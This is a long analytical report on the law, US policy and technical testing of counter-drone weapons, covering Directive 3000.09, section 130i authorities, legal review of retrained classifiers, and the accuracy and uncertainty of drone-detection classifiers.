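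Those uses do not all justify the same response. A direct attack is a hostile act. A drone that flies into the path of a UN helicopter may justify force to protect the crew, even if its pilot is only careless. The doubts already discussed apply to a drone that films a UN post, while one that carries cigarettes or scatters leaflets threatens nobody. To stop smuggling or propaganda, a mission would need further authority in its mandate or the host government's help. All of these drones may be Class I, so classifying them correctly would not help the peacekeeper choose a response.

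### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law of war applies regardless of how much a machine does. US policy adds requirements that depend on the machine's role, set out in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued on 25 January 2023. The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" applies both to a gun that fires only at tracks an operator has selected and to one that selects its own.

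According to Just Security, the appropriate level depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail, and the standard does not require constant control. The standard is flexible enough to be practical, but that flexibility also makes it hard to prove that anyone has fallen short.

Three officials conduct the senior review of an autonomous weapon, once before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

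Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four categories from the review. Two have already been described (supervised local defence, and non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets). The other two are semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, and supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.

The exemption for local defence covers staffed installations and platforms with people aboard, but only if the weapon is there to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. A quadcopter that hovers and films may not be attacking, so a gun that selects such drones for itself would seem to need the senior review. A supervised autonomous gun that protects an unstaffed ammunition store or a patrol on foot would seem to need it too.

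Whether the gun counts as autonomous also depends on how the operator selects targets. An operator who taps eight tracks flying together has selected what the directive calls a specific target group. That term excludes general classes and types of target, so if the operator approves "every quadcopter north of the river", the gun is selecting its own targets and counts as autonomous. Just Security raises a related problem with a tank formation that scatters before the attacking drones arrive. If the eight drones split up and three others join them, it is equally unclear which ones the operator has approved.

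An exempt weapon skips the senior review but still has to meet the directive's other requirements:

- Testers must check its hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt.
- It must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further input.
- Its interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.
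- Relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain its technology and data sources.
- Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Officials also have to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before development and once before fielding. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region, may not use the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. For example, if a unit moved a supervised gun from its base to a border crossing to shoot down any drone that films the traffic, the use would no longer match the exemption, even though the hardware hadn't changed.

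The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, which leaves room for some mistakes. It gives no figure for "acceptable", so a programme office could accept one wrongly destroyed friendly drone in a hundred engagements or one in ten thousand.

### The changes of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders an update to the directive mentioned earlier and requires a review every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and no public report of a new version had appeared by early December. An unannounced version may exist, but the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

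The memorandum could push the revision in either direction, because it tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment but also requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not order the Pentagon to drop the human-judgment standard or widen the exemptions. Still, the general pressure is towards speed, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate memo that aims to shorten approvals for counter-drone weapons.

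Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the memorandum. In a letter published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), he put six questions to the defence secretary, first asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire on US troops. That question covered recommendations from decision-support software as well as weapons that fire by themselves, which is the right scope for counter-drone work because a person may approve a shot based on a wrong label. Gallego also argued that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident, and that this gives adversaries a reason to provoke one. The letter contains no evidence that any adversary has tried.

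The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future anticipates a move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. But the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement.

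The chapter is more useful as a sign of future direction than as a rule for crews, because it does not authorise anyone to fire. A base crew with one minute to act works from its rules of engagement and air-defence orders. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Even if that is accurate, it does not cover older automatic guns such as Goalkeeper, which few people would call AI.

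Congress may write some of these requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require covered systems to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. In counter-drone work, a near miss might be a crew cancelling an engagement two seconds before hitting a police drone. At present, people outside the unit might never learn of such a case.

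Liang sees these provisions as an attempt to elaborate on "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* objects that the bill never details what that judgment would look like. The objection seems fair, because a system could have a stop button and perfect records while its operator approves every prompt in half a second. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check performance, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

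The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. The final text was still uncertain in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported then that support in the defence bill was doubtful for a related proposal to create a new command for autonomous warfare.

International talks have produced no new rules either. In November more than 120 countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons and agreed to spend two more years on binding or non-binding proposals, according to Mother Jones. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the forum requires everyone's agreement, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

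Even the stricter proposals would allow most counter-drone weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to military objectives. The ban would not cover a gun that engages only drones, but the gun would still have to distinguish military drones from civilian ones.

### Legal reviews and retrained classifiers

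Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges its parties to review a new weapon before adopting it, to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Huijgen and Janssens cite the view that this duty also binds other states as customary law. That view is open to dispute, since only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews. United States policy, set out in the directive, requires a legal review whenever a military department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

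Huijgen and Janssens hold that the review covers software that forms an integral part of the targeting decision, but not a program that only collects data. A classifier whose label triggers an intercept recommendation would seem to be covered. The duty to review comes from the law of war, and human rights law, which governs peacetime, has no equivalent. A police force could therefore buy the same classifier without anyone having to review it in this way.

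A review can establish that a weapon is able to distinguish targets in its intended setting. It can also attach conditions, such as "only over water" or "only after an operator confirms the camera picture". It cannot settle whether a particular shot will be proportionate, because that depends on who is underneath at the time.

Retraining causes a different problem, because the crew may be using a version of the classifier that the reviewers did not examine. Suppose testers run the classifier on 1,000 tracks, 900 of attack drones and 100 of a delivery drone model that aid agencies fly. Engineers then retrain the classifier on new footage of attack drones.

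| | Version the lawyers reviewed | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drones labelled correctly | 855 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
| Delivery drones labelled correctly | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0 per cent | 97.1 per cent |
| Delivery drones labelled as attack drones | 5 | 20 |

The new version has higher overall accuracy, but it mistakes 20 in 100 delivery drones for attackers, up from 5. A lawyer's acceptance of the earlier error rate does not extend to the new one, and the lawyer may never learn of the change if the engineers report only overall accuracy.

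The directive partly addresses this. After a system's initial operational testing, further changes must undergo tests to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. A weapon that went through the senior review needs a new one if its algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. Most anti-drone guns are exempt from that review, so their safeguards are retesting and a legal review of any "modification". The directive defines neither "modification" nor "substantially", so it is unclear whether a weekly update with new images counts. It also requires that engineers can reprogram such systems quickly, which helps them correct errors but can also introduce new ones.

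The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This restriction is useful because it would stop a manufacturer from sending a new classifier to a base without telling the government. However, government approval of an update is not the same as a legal review.

Continuous monitoring would catch some of what a review misses, but officials may not have planned for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects in 2026. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such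 projects, some of those surveyed were at an early stage, and the report covers military AI in general. Still, the department's own guidelines include monitoring, and these officials would be expected to know whether it was planned.

Huijgen and Janssens propose that developers register their research design in advance with a trusted party and record every later update. Reviewers could then trace how a classifier changed and challenge claims about its safety. No law requires this. The records would show more about how developers built the software than about how it performs over a new battlefield.

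A more direct remedy would be for the legal review to approve limits on error rates instead of a single version. The lawyers could require every new version to pass a standard set of test flights before any unit installs it, with separate maximum error rates for aid, police and friendly drones. In the example above, the retrained classifier would fail on delivery drones despite its better average. Someone would have to keep adding flights to the set, because a version could pass every test and still misjudge a model of aid drone that the tests didn't include.

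## Who may bring down a drone in peacetime

At home in peacetime there is usually no declared hostile force, so anyone stopping a drone needs another legal power. In the United States, that power has to override several criminal laws. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying or seizing an aircraft is a crime. Intercepting a drone's radio link may break the wiretap laws, and taking over its controls may count as computer hacking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Jamming can also break Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids wilful interference with licensed radio signals.

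The mix of aircraft is different too. Above an American suburb, a drone most likely belongs to a hobbyist, a surveyor, a delivery firm or the police. Even a pilot who breaks the rules may be harmless. Commercial UAV News' *The Rising Threat Landscape* describes families who brought a new birthday or Christmas drone to the National Mall in Washington, unaware that the airspace was closed to drones.

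### Section 130i, clause by clause

The US military's main domestic power is section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2016 and last amended on 18 December 2025. The section, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, lets the defence secretary authorise troops, civilian employees and trained contractors to act against drones despite criminal laws on aircraft piracy, destruction of aircraft, computer fraud, satellite interference and interception of communications. The earlier U.S. Code text did not mention contractors, but it excused more offences because it set aside "any provision of title 18", the main federal criminal code.

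The power in section 130i protects only a "covered facility or asset", including the people physically present there. The site must be in the United States and relate directly to one of eleven kinds of mission, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence or special operations. The defence secretary must also have identified it through a risk assessment, consulting the transportation secretary about the airspace. One of the eleven is a general category for other sites closed to the public, but the defence secretary must find each one critical to national defence and certify this to Congress and others. A recruiting office in a shopping centre would probably not qualify, so its staff could not use the power against a drone outside.

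**Threat.** The drone must threaten the safety or security of that facility. Congress left the definition of "threat" to the defence secretary, again in consultation with the transportation secretary, so it can change without new legislation.

**Permitted actions.** The section allows six kinds of action, if they are necessary to mitigate the threat:

- detecting, identifying and tracking the drone, including by intercepting its control signals
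- warning its operator
- disrupting control, for example by jamming
- seizing control
- confiscating the drone
- using reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it

Crews need not try these in order, but the military's guidance must require them to give "all due consideration" to privacy, property damage and injury. It must also require them to consider, when practicable, identifying or warning the operator before taking any of the last four actions. A crew may skip the warning if it would endanger people, help a suspect escape or jeopardise an investigation. Due consideration is a fairly weak duty, since a crew can weigh the danger to a parked car and still decide to fire. The firmer limits are that the action must be necessary and any force reasonable.

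The Pentagon must coordinate with the transportation secretary and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, before it implements the section in any way that might affect aviation safety or the use of airspace. If the transportation secretary warns of harm to civil aviation, the defence secretary must consult on how to reduce it. Neither the transportation secretary nor the FAA has an explicit veto over an engagement.

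Most of this coordination happens long before a drone appears. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, described the process in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*. The commander of a covered base plans its defence, then tells the FAA which sensors and jammers the base will use and how it will avoid disrupting nearby airports.

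### Federal agents and local police

The Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice have had a similar power since 2018. In December 2025 Congress extended it beyond threats to covered facilities, so their agents may also act when "necessary to enforce the law, protect the public". This power is broader than any in section 130i. A separate section of the U.S. Code covers nuclear weapons laboratories and plants.

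The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the same December legislation, also gave counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. Previously, local officers could disable a drone only after the FBI had deputised them, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*. Under a rule in force since 1 July 2026, officers who only detect drones and warn their operators take an online course of about an hour. Those who jam, seize or destroy drones need two weeks of training at an FBI centre in Alabama. Only 61 officers from 46 agencies had completed the longer course when the rule was published.

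Section 130i leaves the secretary to define the threat, and the rule does so. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* and the sections that follow it, a threat is credible if a reasonable person with the operator's training would conclude that the drone poses an "articulable risk", meaning one the operator can put into words. The evidence may include an approach towards the site, a suspicious load, a failure to respond to warnings or specific intelligence. Jamming, seizing or destroying a drone also requires a current sign that the particular drone poses a risk.

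Past flights alone do not establish a credible threat, but they can make weak evidence of a new flight sufficient. Suppose drones have dropped phones into a prison yard on ten Friday nights. A detection at the usual hour on the eleventh Friday could then establish a credible threat, even though it would prove little by itself. The legal finding would depend heavily on the detector, and if the detector had mistaken an owl for a drone, the history of smuggling would make the false detection easier to believe.

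A certified operator must make the final decision and personally execute the command. A police chief may order the operator to hold back, but may not order a jamming attempt when the operator finds the conditions are not met. This seems to rule out an operator-supervised autonomous weapon for local police, because the operator would not execute each engagement. Software that ranks tracks seems acceptable, since "threat triage and prioritization" is a support function under the rule.

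The rule also requires using the least disruptive means that would work and making reasonable efforts to check that the target is not a known authorised aircraft. A new software version needs fresh coordination with regulators only if it materially changes radio emissions or other factors that could affect aviation safety. A retrained classifier that mistakes more delivery drones for threats could therefore probably go into service without new coordination.

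Whether radio law allows local agencies to use counter-drone systems is still in dispute. On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave qualifying local agencies permission to use approved systems for 180 days. Its staff also concluded that Section 333 doesn't apply to federal counter-drone work and that local agencies may share the federal government's immunity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has challenged this. CTIA argues that Congress never exempted local agencies from Section 333 and that they do not act as agents of the federal government. The first argument has some force, because the SAFER SKIES Act names the laws it sets aside and Section 333 is not among them. If the 180 days run from the order's release, the permission ends on 29 December 2026 unless the FCC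 extends it.

Local police and the FBI already use these powers on a large scale. FBI director Kash Patel credited their joint work at the 2026 World Cup with seizing more than 700 drones, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. That figure does not show how many were dangerous.

### The Pentagon guidance of December 2025

On 8 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed new guidance for the military's use of section 130i. It replaced about ten older memoranda, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense). Congress had ordered an update within 120 days of 23 December 2024, so the guidance came more than seven months late.

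Breaking Defense reports that commanders could previously engage a drone only inside the base's fence line. That limit came from policy rather than section 130i, which does not specify where the drone must be. The new guidance removes the limit but does not specify how far beyond the fence a commander may act. An Army spokesperson said the department expects commanders to coordinate on any action beyond the fence.

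The guidance also counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat. This threshold is lower than in self-defence, where filming alone is rarely enough to justify force, and it makes more sense for jamming or a takeover signal than for gunfire. Breaking Defense concludes that commanders may now shoot down a drone that surveils a designated facility without permission. But section 130i still requires the action to be necessary, so gunfire would be hard to justify where a patrol could tell the pilot to land.

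Officials have described this change in two ways. The fact sheet refers to unauthorised surveillance, while Ross said that unauthorised flights are a surveillance threat even before they cross the perimeter. Fletcher, in *Military Times*, takes this to include all unauthorised flights in the vicinity of a base. The difference determines what a crew has to establish. Suppose a wedding photographer flies a drone 300 m from the fence, without the permission required in that airspace, and points its camera at the couple. She poses no surveillance threat on the narrower reading, because she isn't surveilling the base, but on the broader reading her lack of permission is enough. The broader reading is easier to apply with software, which can compare a drone's position with a map of restricted airspace, but it would include many more harmless people.

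Commanders judge each case on the "totality of circumstances", meaning everything they know at the time. The fact sheet adds that the department avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to give them flexibility.

There is a good case for flexible engagement criteria. In *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input* (Vincent, 2026), a task-force spokesman says that what works in Alaska may not work in Arizona, and that barracks and runways have different needs. A remote missile site can use a jammer that would be reckless to use beside a civilian airport. Fixed criteria can also catch harmless drones and miss hostile ones. For example, a rule to engage anything that hovers for two minutes would catch a drone inspecting power lines and miss an attacker that flies straight in.

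However, this discretion leaves no fixed legal threshold for a classifier's output to meet. Suppose the software puts the chance that a drone carries a suspicious load at 80 per cent. A base that jams at 70 per cent would act and one that jams at 90 would not, and neither commander would have broken a department-wide threshold. After a mistake, an investigator could ask whether the decision was reasonable, but would have no common standard for how much weight the 80 per cent deserved. Commanders had 60 days to write procedures for their own bases, which may settle the question at each base but not consistently across them.

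It would be better to require particular facts than to set a single minimum classification score for the whole military, because an 80 per cent score from one product may be much more reliable than the same score from another. The July rule for local police also relies on the totality of circumstances, but it requires a current sign of risk from the specific aircraft and the least disruptive effective response. The Pentagon could add both requirements and still let commanders choose how to meet them.

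Commercial UAV News criticizes the United States for having no detailed public rules of engagement for drones at home. The July rule has since filled much of that gap for local police but does not bind the military.

### The agreement of November 2026

Jammers and lasers can endanger airliners as well as drones, so the FAA also has to assess them. On 9 November 2026, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced an agreement on how to test and deploy counter-drone systems (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). The FAA will assess the safety risk of proposed systems, share data on any unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the danger. It can also restrict the airspace or take other measures of its own if it wants more protection.

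That remedy protects aircraft by keeping them away from the system. The press release mentions no FAA power to stop another department from using a system, although the full agreement may contain one. The departments have not published the agreement, and FAA official Liam McKenna said anyone who wants it must file a freedom of information request. He said the agreement sets out each department's role and what the departments must send the FAA for a safety assessment. An interagency list of approved technologies will eventually follow.

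UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* reports that McKenna told Reuters the FAA had already approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone deployments with the Pentagon and Homeland Security, and that approval for some law enforcement systems might take 24 hours. A day may be enough to check a familiar jammer against a map of airports, but probably not to test how often a new classifier mistakes a light aircraft for a drone. Hegseth has cited lasers on the southern border as proof that such weapons can work safely alongside civil aviation, but the events around El Paso earlier in the year cast doubt on that claim.

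### Lithuania and Germany

In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. The army therefore mainly has to establish where the drone is and whether it has permission to be there. Software can help more with this than with judging whether a drone is conducting surveillance, because a radar track and a list of approved flights can supply much of the information. The test suits a border that military drones have crossed, but it would be too broad for a city with many careless hobbyists.

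In October 2025 Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police stop drones with jammers or lasers, or shoot them down in cases of acute threat or serious harm. Using soldiers at home is more sensitive there. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it would have sacrificed innocent people aboard. That objection does not apply to drones, which carry nobody, but the constitution still limits what soldiers may do inside the country.

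### One quadcopter outside the fence

Suppose an unknown quadcopter hovers over a public road, 400 m outside the fence of a US military base. The classifier labels it "quadcopter, 97 per cent". The drone broadcasts no Remote ID, and a radio sensor traces its control signal to a parked car. The base has a jammer, and its commander must decide whether to use it.

| Question under US rules | What the AI can supply | What it cannot supply |
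|---|---|---|
| Is the base a covered facility? | A stored copy of the designation | The designation itself, which is a legal act |
| Is the flight authorised? | Position on an airspace map, matches with flight plans | A permission that nobody entered in the database |
| Is the drone surveilling the base? | Hover time, camera direction, similar earlier flights | What the pilot is recording, and why |
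| Is a warning practicable? | The probable location of the pilot | Whether a patrol can safely approach the car |
| Is jamming necessary? | Course, speed, time to the fence | Whether a gentler step would be enough |
| What could jamming harm? | Known aircraft and radio users nearby | A cyclist now under the drone, an unlisted medical flight |

So far, the case for jamming is weak. The missing broadcast may be due to carelessness, and a camera that faces the base may be filming a protest at the gate. Section 130i requires due consideration of free speech, but sensors cannot distinguish a journalist from a spy. Since the drone is hovering and the probable pilot has been located, the sensible first step is to send a patrol to the car. The patrol may need local police, because authority to act against a drone beyond the fence does not by itself give soldiers a general power to question people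 on a public road.

Now suppose the quadcopter turns towards the base at 20 m/s. It will reach the fence in 20 seconds, too soon for a patrol to respond. The classifier's label has not changed, but the approach is much better evidence of a threat than the hovering was. The commander therefore has a far stronger case for jamming, provided the drone is unlikely to fall on anyone.

If a city police team were protecting a stadium from the same quadcopter, its certified operator would have to make that decision. The operator could treat the drone's approach as a current sign of risk, but would first have to make reasonable efforts to check that it wasn't a known authorised aircraft, such as a broadcaster's. With 20 seconds left, that check is feasible only if the team already has the list of authorised flights on screen.

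## What tests of drone classifiers show

The base commander and the stadium operator both start from a classifier's label, "quadcopter, 97 per cent". That label is worth acting on only if the classifier can tell a drone from harmless things that fly at similar heights and speeds, mainly birds and occasionally balloons. Researchers have tested classifiers on public datasets and in radar laboratories, and police forces have tested whole systems at a working airport. Many published accuracy figures exceed 95 per cent, but few were measured in conditions like those at a base or a stadium.

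### How a classifier tells a drone from a bird or a balloon

Classifiers usually combine several cues, since any one of them may be absent.

| Cue | Drone | Bird | Balloon | When the cue is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar size | Small | Often about the same | Depends on the material | Near trees and walls, which return stronger echoes |
| Micro-Doppler | Fast, regular blade rotation | Slow wingbeats | None | At long range, or with thin plastic blades |
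| Flight pattern | Straight legs, hovering, sharp turns | Curves, flapping, gliding | Drifts with the wind | In the first seconds of a track, or when a bird glides straight |
| Radio signature | Control and video link | None | Usually none | On a stored route, with an unfamiliar model, or among a city's other signals |
| Image shape | Arms and rotors | Wings, changing outline | Rounded, no rotors | In fog or darkness, or when the object covers only a few pixels |

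Radar cross-section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a value of about 10 cm², roughly the area of a large postage stamp, for the DJI Mini 2, a popular small quadcopter. A radar can detect a drone with that cross-section from several kilometres away in open sky, but can barely detect it in front of trees or a wall. Cross-section also doesn't help much in telling drones from birds. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites experiments in which small drones and birds had similar cross-sections, so a threshold low enough to include the drones will also include birds.

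Micro-Doppler is more distinctive. A moving object shifts the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where v is its speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength. The factor of 2 is needed because the motion affects the wave on the way out and again on the way back. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a drone approaching at 20 m/s shifts the echo by about 1.3 kHz. Its blade tips may move at 100 m/s, which shifts the echo by about 6.7 kHz, upwards while a blade approaches and downwards while it recedes.

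The pattern of frequency shifts around the main radar echo is called the micro-Doppler signature. A bird's wing moving at 5 m/s would shift its part of the echo by only about 0.3 kHz, and a gliding bird adds almost no shift. The signature can reveal even a hovering drone, whose body produces no shift.

Thin plastic blades reflect very little radar energy. Yerushalimov and colleagues say that even advanced radars can typically detect the blades' micro-Doppler signature only out to about 1 km. In the earlier example of a drone detected at 2,000 m, a crew that waits for this signature uses up 40 of its 68 seconds.

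Laboratory measurements suggest that the signature of a very small drone is also much simpler than the formula implies. For *Drone Carry-on Weight and Wind Flow Assessment via Micro-Doppler Analysis* (2025), Vovchuk, Torgovitsky and colleagues hovered a DJI Mini 2 in a chamber that absorbs stray radio echoes and measured its radar return for ten seconds at a time. They found a single line near 340 Hz instead of a broad spread. The line comes from the echo strengthening and weakening twice in each turn of a rotor, not from the blade-tip shift, so 340 Hz means about 170 turns a second whatever wavelength the radar uses. The line was barely detectable at wavelengths around 3 cm, which many surveillance radars use.

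The line carries useful information about payload, because a loaded drone must spin its rotors faster. As the load rose from nothing to 120 g, the line moved from 340 to 430 Hz. Wind moves the line too, but in a wind tunnel it split in two because the front and rear rotors turned at different speeds. The gap between the two lines was 16 Hz for every metre per second of wind and did not depend on the load.

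If the lines are at 397 and 349 Hz, the 48 Hz gap means a wind of 3 m/s. The upper line is 57 Hz above 340 Hz. The wind accounts for 12 Hz of that rise, at 4 Hz per metre per second, and the load accounts for the other 45 Hz. At 0.75 Hz per gram, the drone is carrying 60 g.

A reading like that would help with threat evaluation more than a more precise confidence score for the label "quadcopter". But the results are for one drone model, hovering in a steady and fairly light wind, with a known unloaded frequency. The reading also takes ten seconds of continuous observation, which is more than half of the 18 seconds that may be available for the whole decision.

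### High scores on easier questions

Two of the radar studies also report classification results, but not for telling drones from birds. Rai and colleagues distinguished types of drone movement with 97 per cent accuracy, using simulated radar echoes. Yerushalimov and colleagues stuck small metal-foil patterns on a drone's blades and trained a neural network to tell the patterns apart. They tried 43 arrangements in the chamber and fewer outdoors. The network worked reliably when the signal was only about five times as strong as the noise.

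Those stickers might help identify friendly drones, since they need no power and weigh far less than a transponder, but an attacker has no reason to fit one. The outdoor flights stayed within 20 m of the radar, at a height of 1.5 m, so the suggested range of several kilometres is a projection.

The revised version of *DroneShield-AI*, the project whose threat formula appeared earlier, is unusually frank about what good scores can hide. Its developer tested separate radio, sound and image detectors on real recordings:

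- **Radio.** The detector missed 13 of 1,776 samples that contained a drone and raised 14 false alarms in 384 samples that did not. It was much worse at classifying the signal, getting only about 65 per cent right among four classes. Two models from the same manufacturer accounted for many of the errors.
- **Sound.** The detector reached 98.1 per cent. A simple method using four features of the sound reached 93.3 per cent on the same recordings, however, because the drone-free clips came from unrelated collections of everyday noises and spoken words. A program could do well by recognising which collection a clip came from.
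- **Images.** The detector scored 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of finding objects in pictures. All 2,200 test pictures contained a drone, so the test could not measure false alarms.

The sound result is a good reason to ask for a simple baseline alongside any high score. The same project's software for recognising coordinated swarms scored 98.5 per cent on simulated flights, but a baseline using 11 summary statistics scored 99.5 per cent.

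None of these studies gives an error rate for birds or balloons, which may be the most important missing figure for a system meant to run all day over a coastal airfield.

### A test of whether uncertainty helps

A classifier can report 90 per cent confidence that an object is a drone when it has strong evidence or very little, and an operator would want to know which. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (Golovchits, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026), a University of Amsterdam study, tested a method intended to distinguish the two cases.

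An ordinary classifier's final layer outputs a probability. The method replaces this layer with an "evidential head", which outputs an amount of evidence for each possible answer. The software adds 1 to each amount, then adds the results to get S. The probability of an answer is its amount plus 1, divided by S. The uncertainty is the number of possible answers divided by S.

With 8 units of evidence for "drone" and none for "no drone", S is 10, the probability of a drone is 90 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.2. With 89 units for and 9 against, the probability is still 90 per cent, but S is 100 and the uncertainty falls to 0.02. If this worked in practice, an operator could treat the two alerts differently.

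The researchers tested the method on three public datasets. One of them, TRIDENT, contains 277 ten-second clips with video, sound and radio recordings, some with a drone and some without. The researchers added artificial noise to the sound and video, and tested on 33 of the clips, cut into 1,320 quarter-second segments. The evidential heads, with a plain average across the three sensors, classified 97.2 per cent of segments correctly, compared with 92.4 per cent for the best conventional system.

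That gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Segments from the same clip are very similar, so there are only 33 independent examples, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 11.1 points. The conventional system also combined its sensors with learned weights instead of a plain average, so the heads may not account for the whole gain.

On thermal video from a dataset called AntiUAV600, the evidential heads did not improve tracking accuracy (0.562 against 0.572). They also produced more false detections. Of 1,735 frames without a drone, the conventional version drew a box in 80, and the evidential version did so in 290.

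The researchers tested the uncertainty figure itself on MM-UAV, a set of ordinary and infrared videos in which the typical drone covers about 40 pixels, or roughly six by six. They checked whether wrong detections had higher uncertainty than right ones, using a scale on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen wrong detection will have higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 87 times in 100.

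Over all detections, the evidential uncertainty and the ordinary confidence score both scored 0.96. This is less impressive than it looks because about 85 per cent of the detections were errors, most with confidence scores so low that no tracker would have used them. Among confident detections, which are the ones an operator would act on, the evidential uncertainty scored 0.82 and the ordinary score 0.87. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidential uncertainty may be no worse than the ordinary score, but it has no advantage on these detections.

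Golovchits and colleagues also tested Dempster's rule, which produced the false certainty about a balloon in the earlier example. It reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on TRIDENT, against 97.2 for plain averaging, a difference well within what chance could produce. Switching off sensors that reported high uncertainty lowered accuracy by 5.7 points at the chosen settings.

When the researchers degraded all three sensors at once, both methods of combining them classified at least 97 per cent of segments as "drone", whether or not a drone was present. Accuracy fell to 64 to 66 per cent, about the same as labelling every segment "drone". A crew in a storm would therefore have received a stream of alarms when the system should have reported that it could not determine whether a drone was present.

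### Three "no drone" answers and a critical alert

Confidence can also be wrong when the classifiers work correctly. While testing *DroneShield-AI*, its developer ran the three trained detectors on background noise. All three correctly classified it as "no drone", but the combined threat score was 0.68, in the design's "critical" band.

Each detector gave a confidence score for its own answer. The formula that combined the scores treated each one as confidence that a drone was present. This was correct for "drone" answers, but when a detector answered "no drone" with high confidence, the formula counted that as high confidence that there was a drone.

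The faulty formula raises the alert as the detectors' confidence that no drone is present increases. Suppose each detector gives a 75 per cent probability that no drone is present, and the context score is zero. The three sensor weights add up to 0.90, so the formula gives 0.90 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The correct input is the 25 per cent probability that a drone is present, which gives about 0.23 and an instruction to log and monitor.

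The developer has since fixed this by adding a separate figure for the probability that a drone is present. Testing only with drone recordings would not have revealed the fault, and neither would checking each detector separately, because each was right.

The same paper's abstract still gives an accuracy of 96.1 per cent for the combined system, although the revision says that no combined accuracy can be reported. The radio, sound and image detectors were trained on recordings of different events, so there was no flight on which all three could be tested together. In a simulation, combining them improved results very slightly when their errors were independent and worsened results somewhat when the errors tended to coincide.

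### Trials in the field

Over three days in September 2021, INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's Gardermoen airport while more than 2,025 aircraft took off or landed. According to INTERPOL (2022), the organisers ran 61 tests over 52 flights, recorded what each operator's screen showed and compared it with the drone's flight log.

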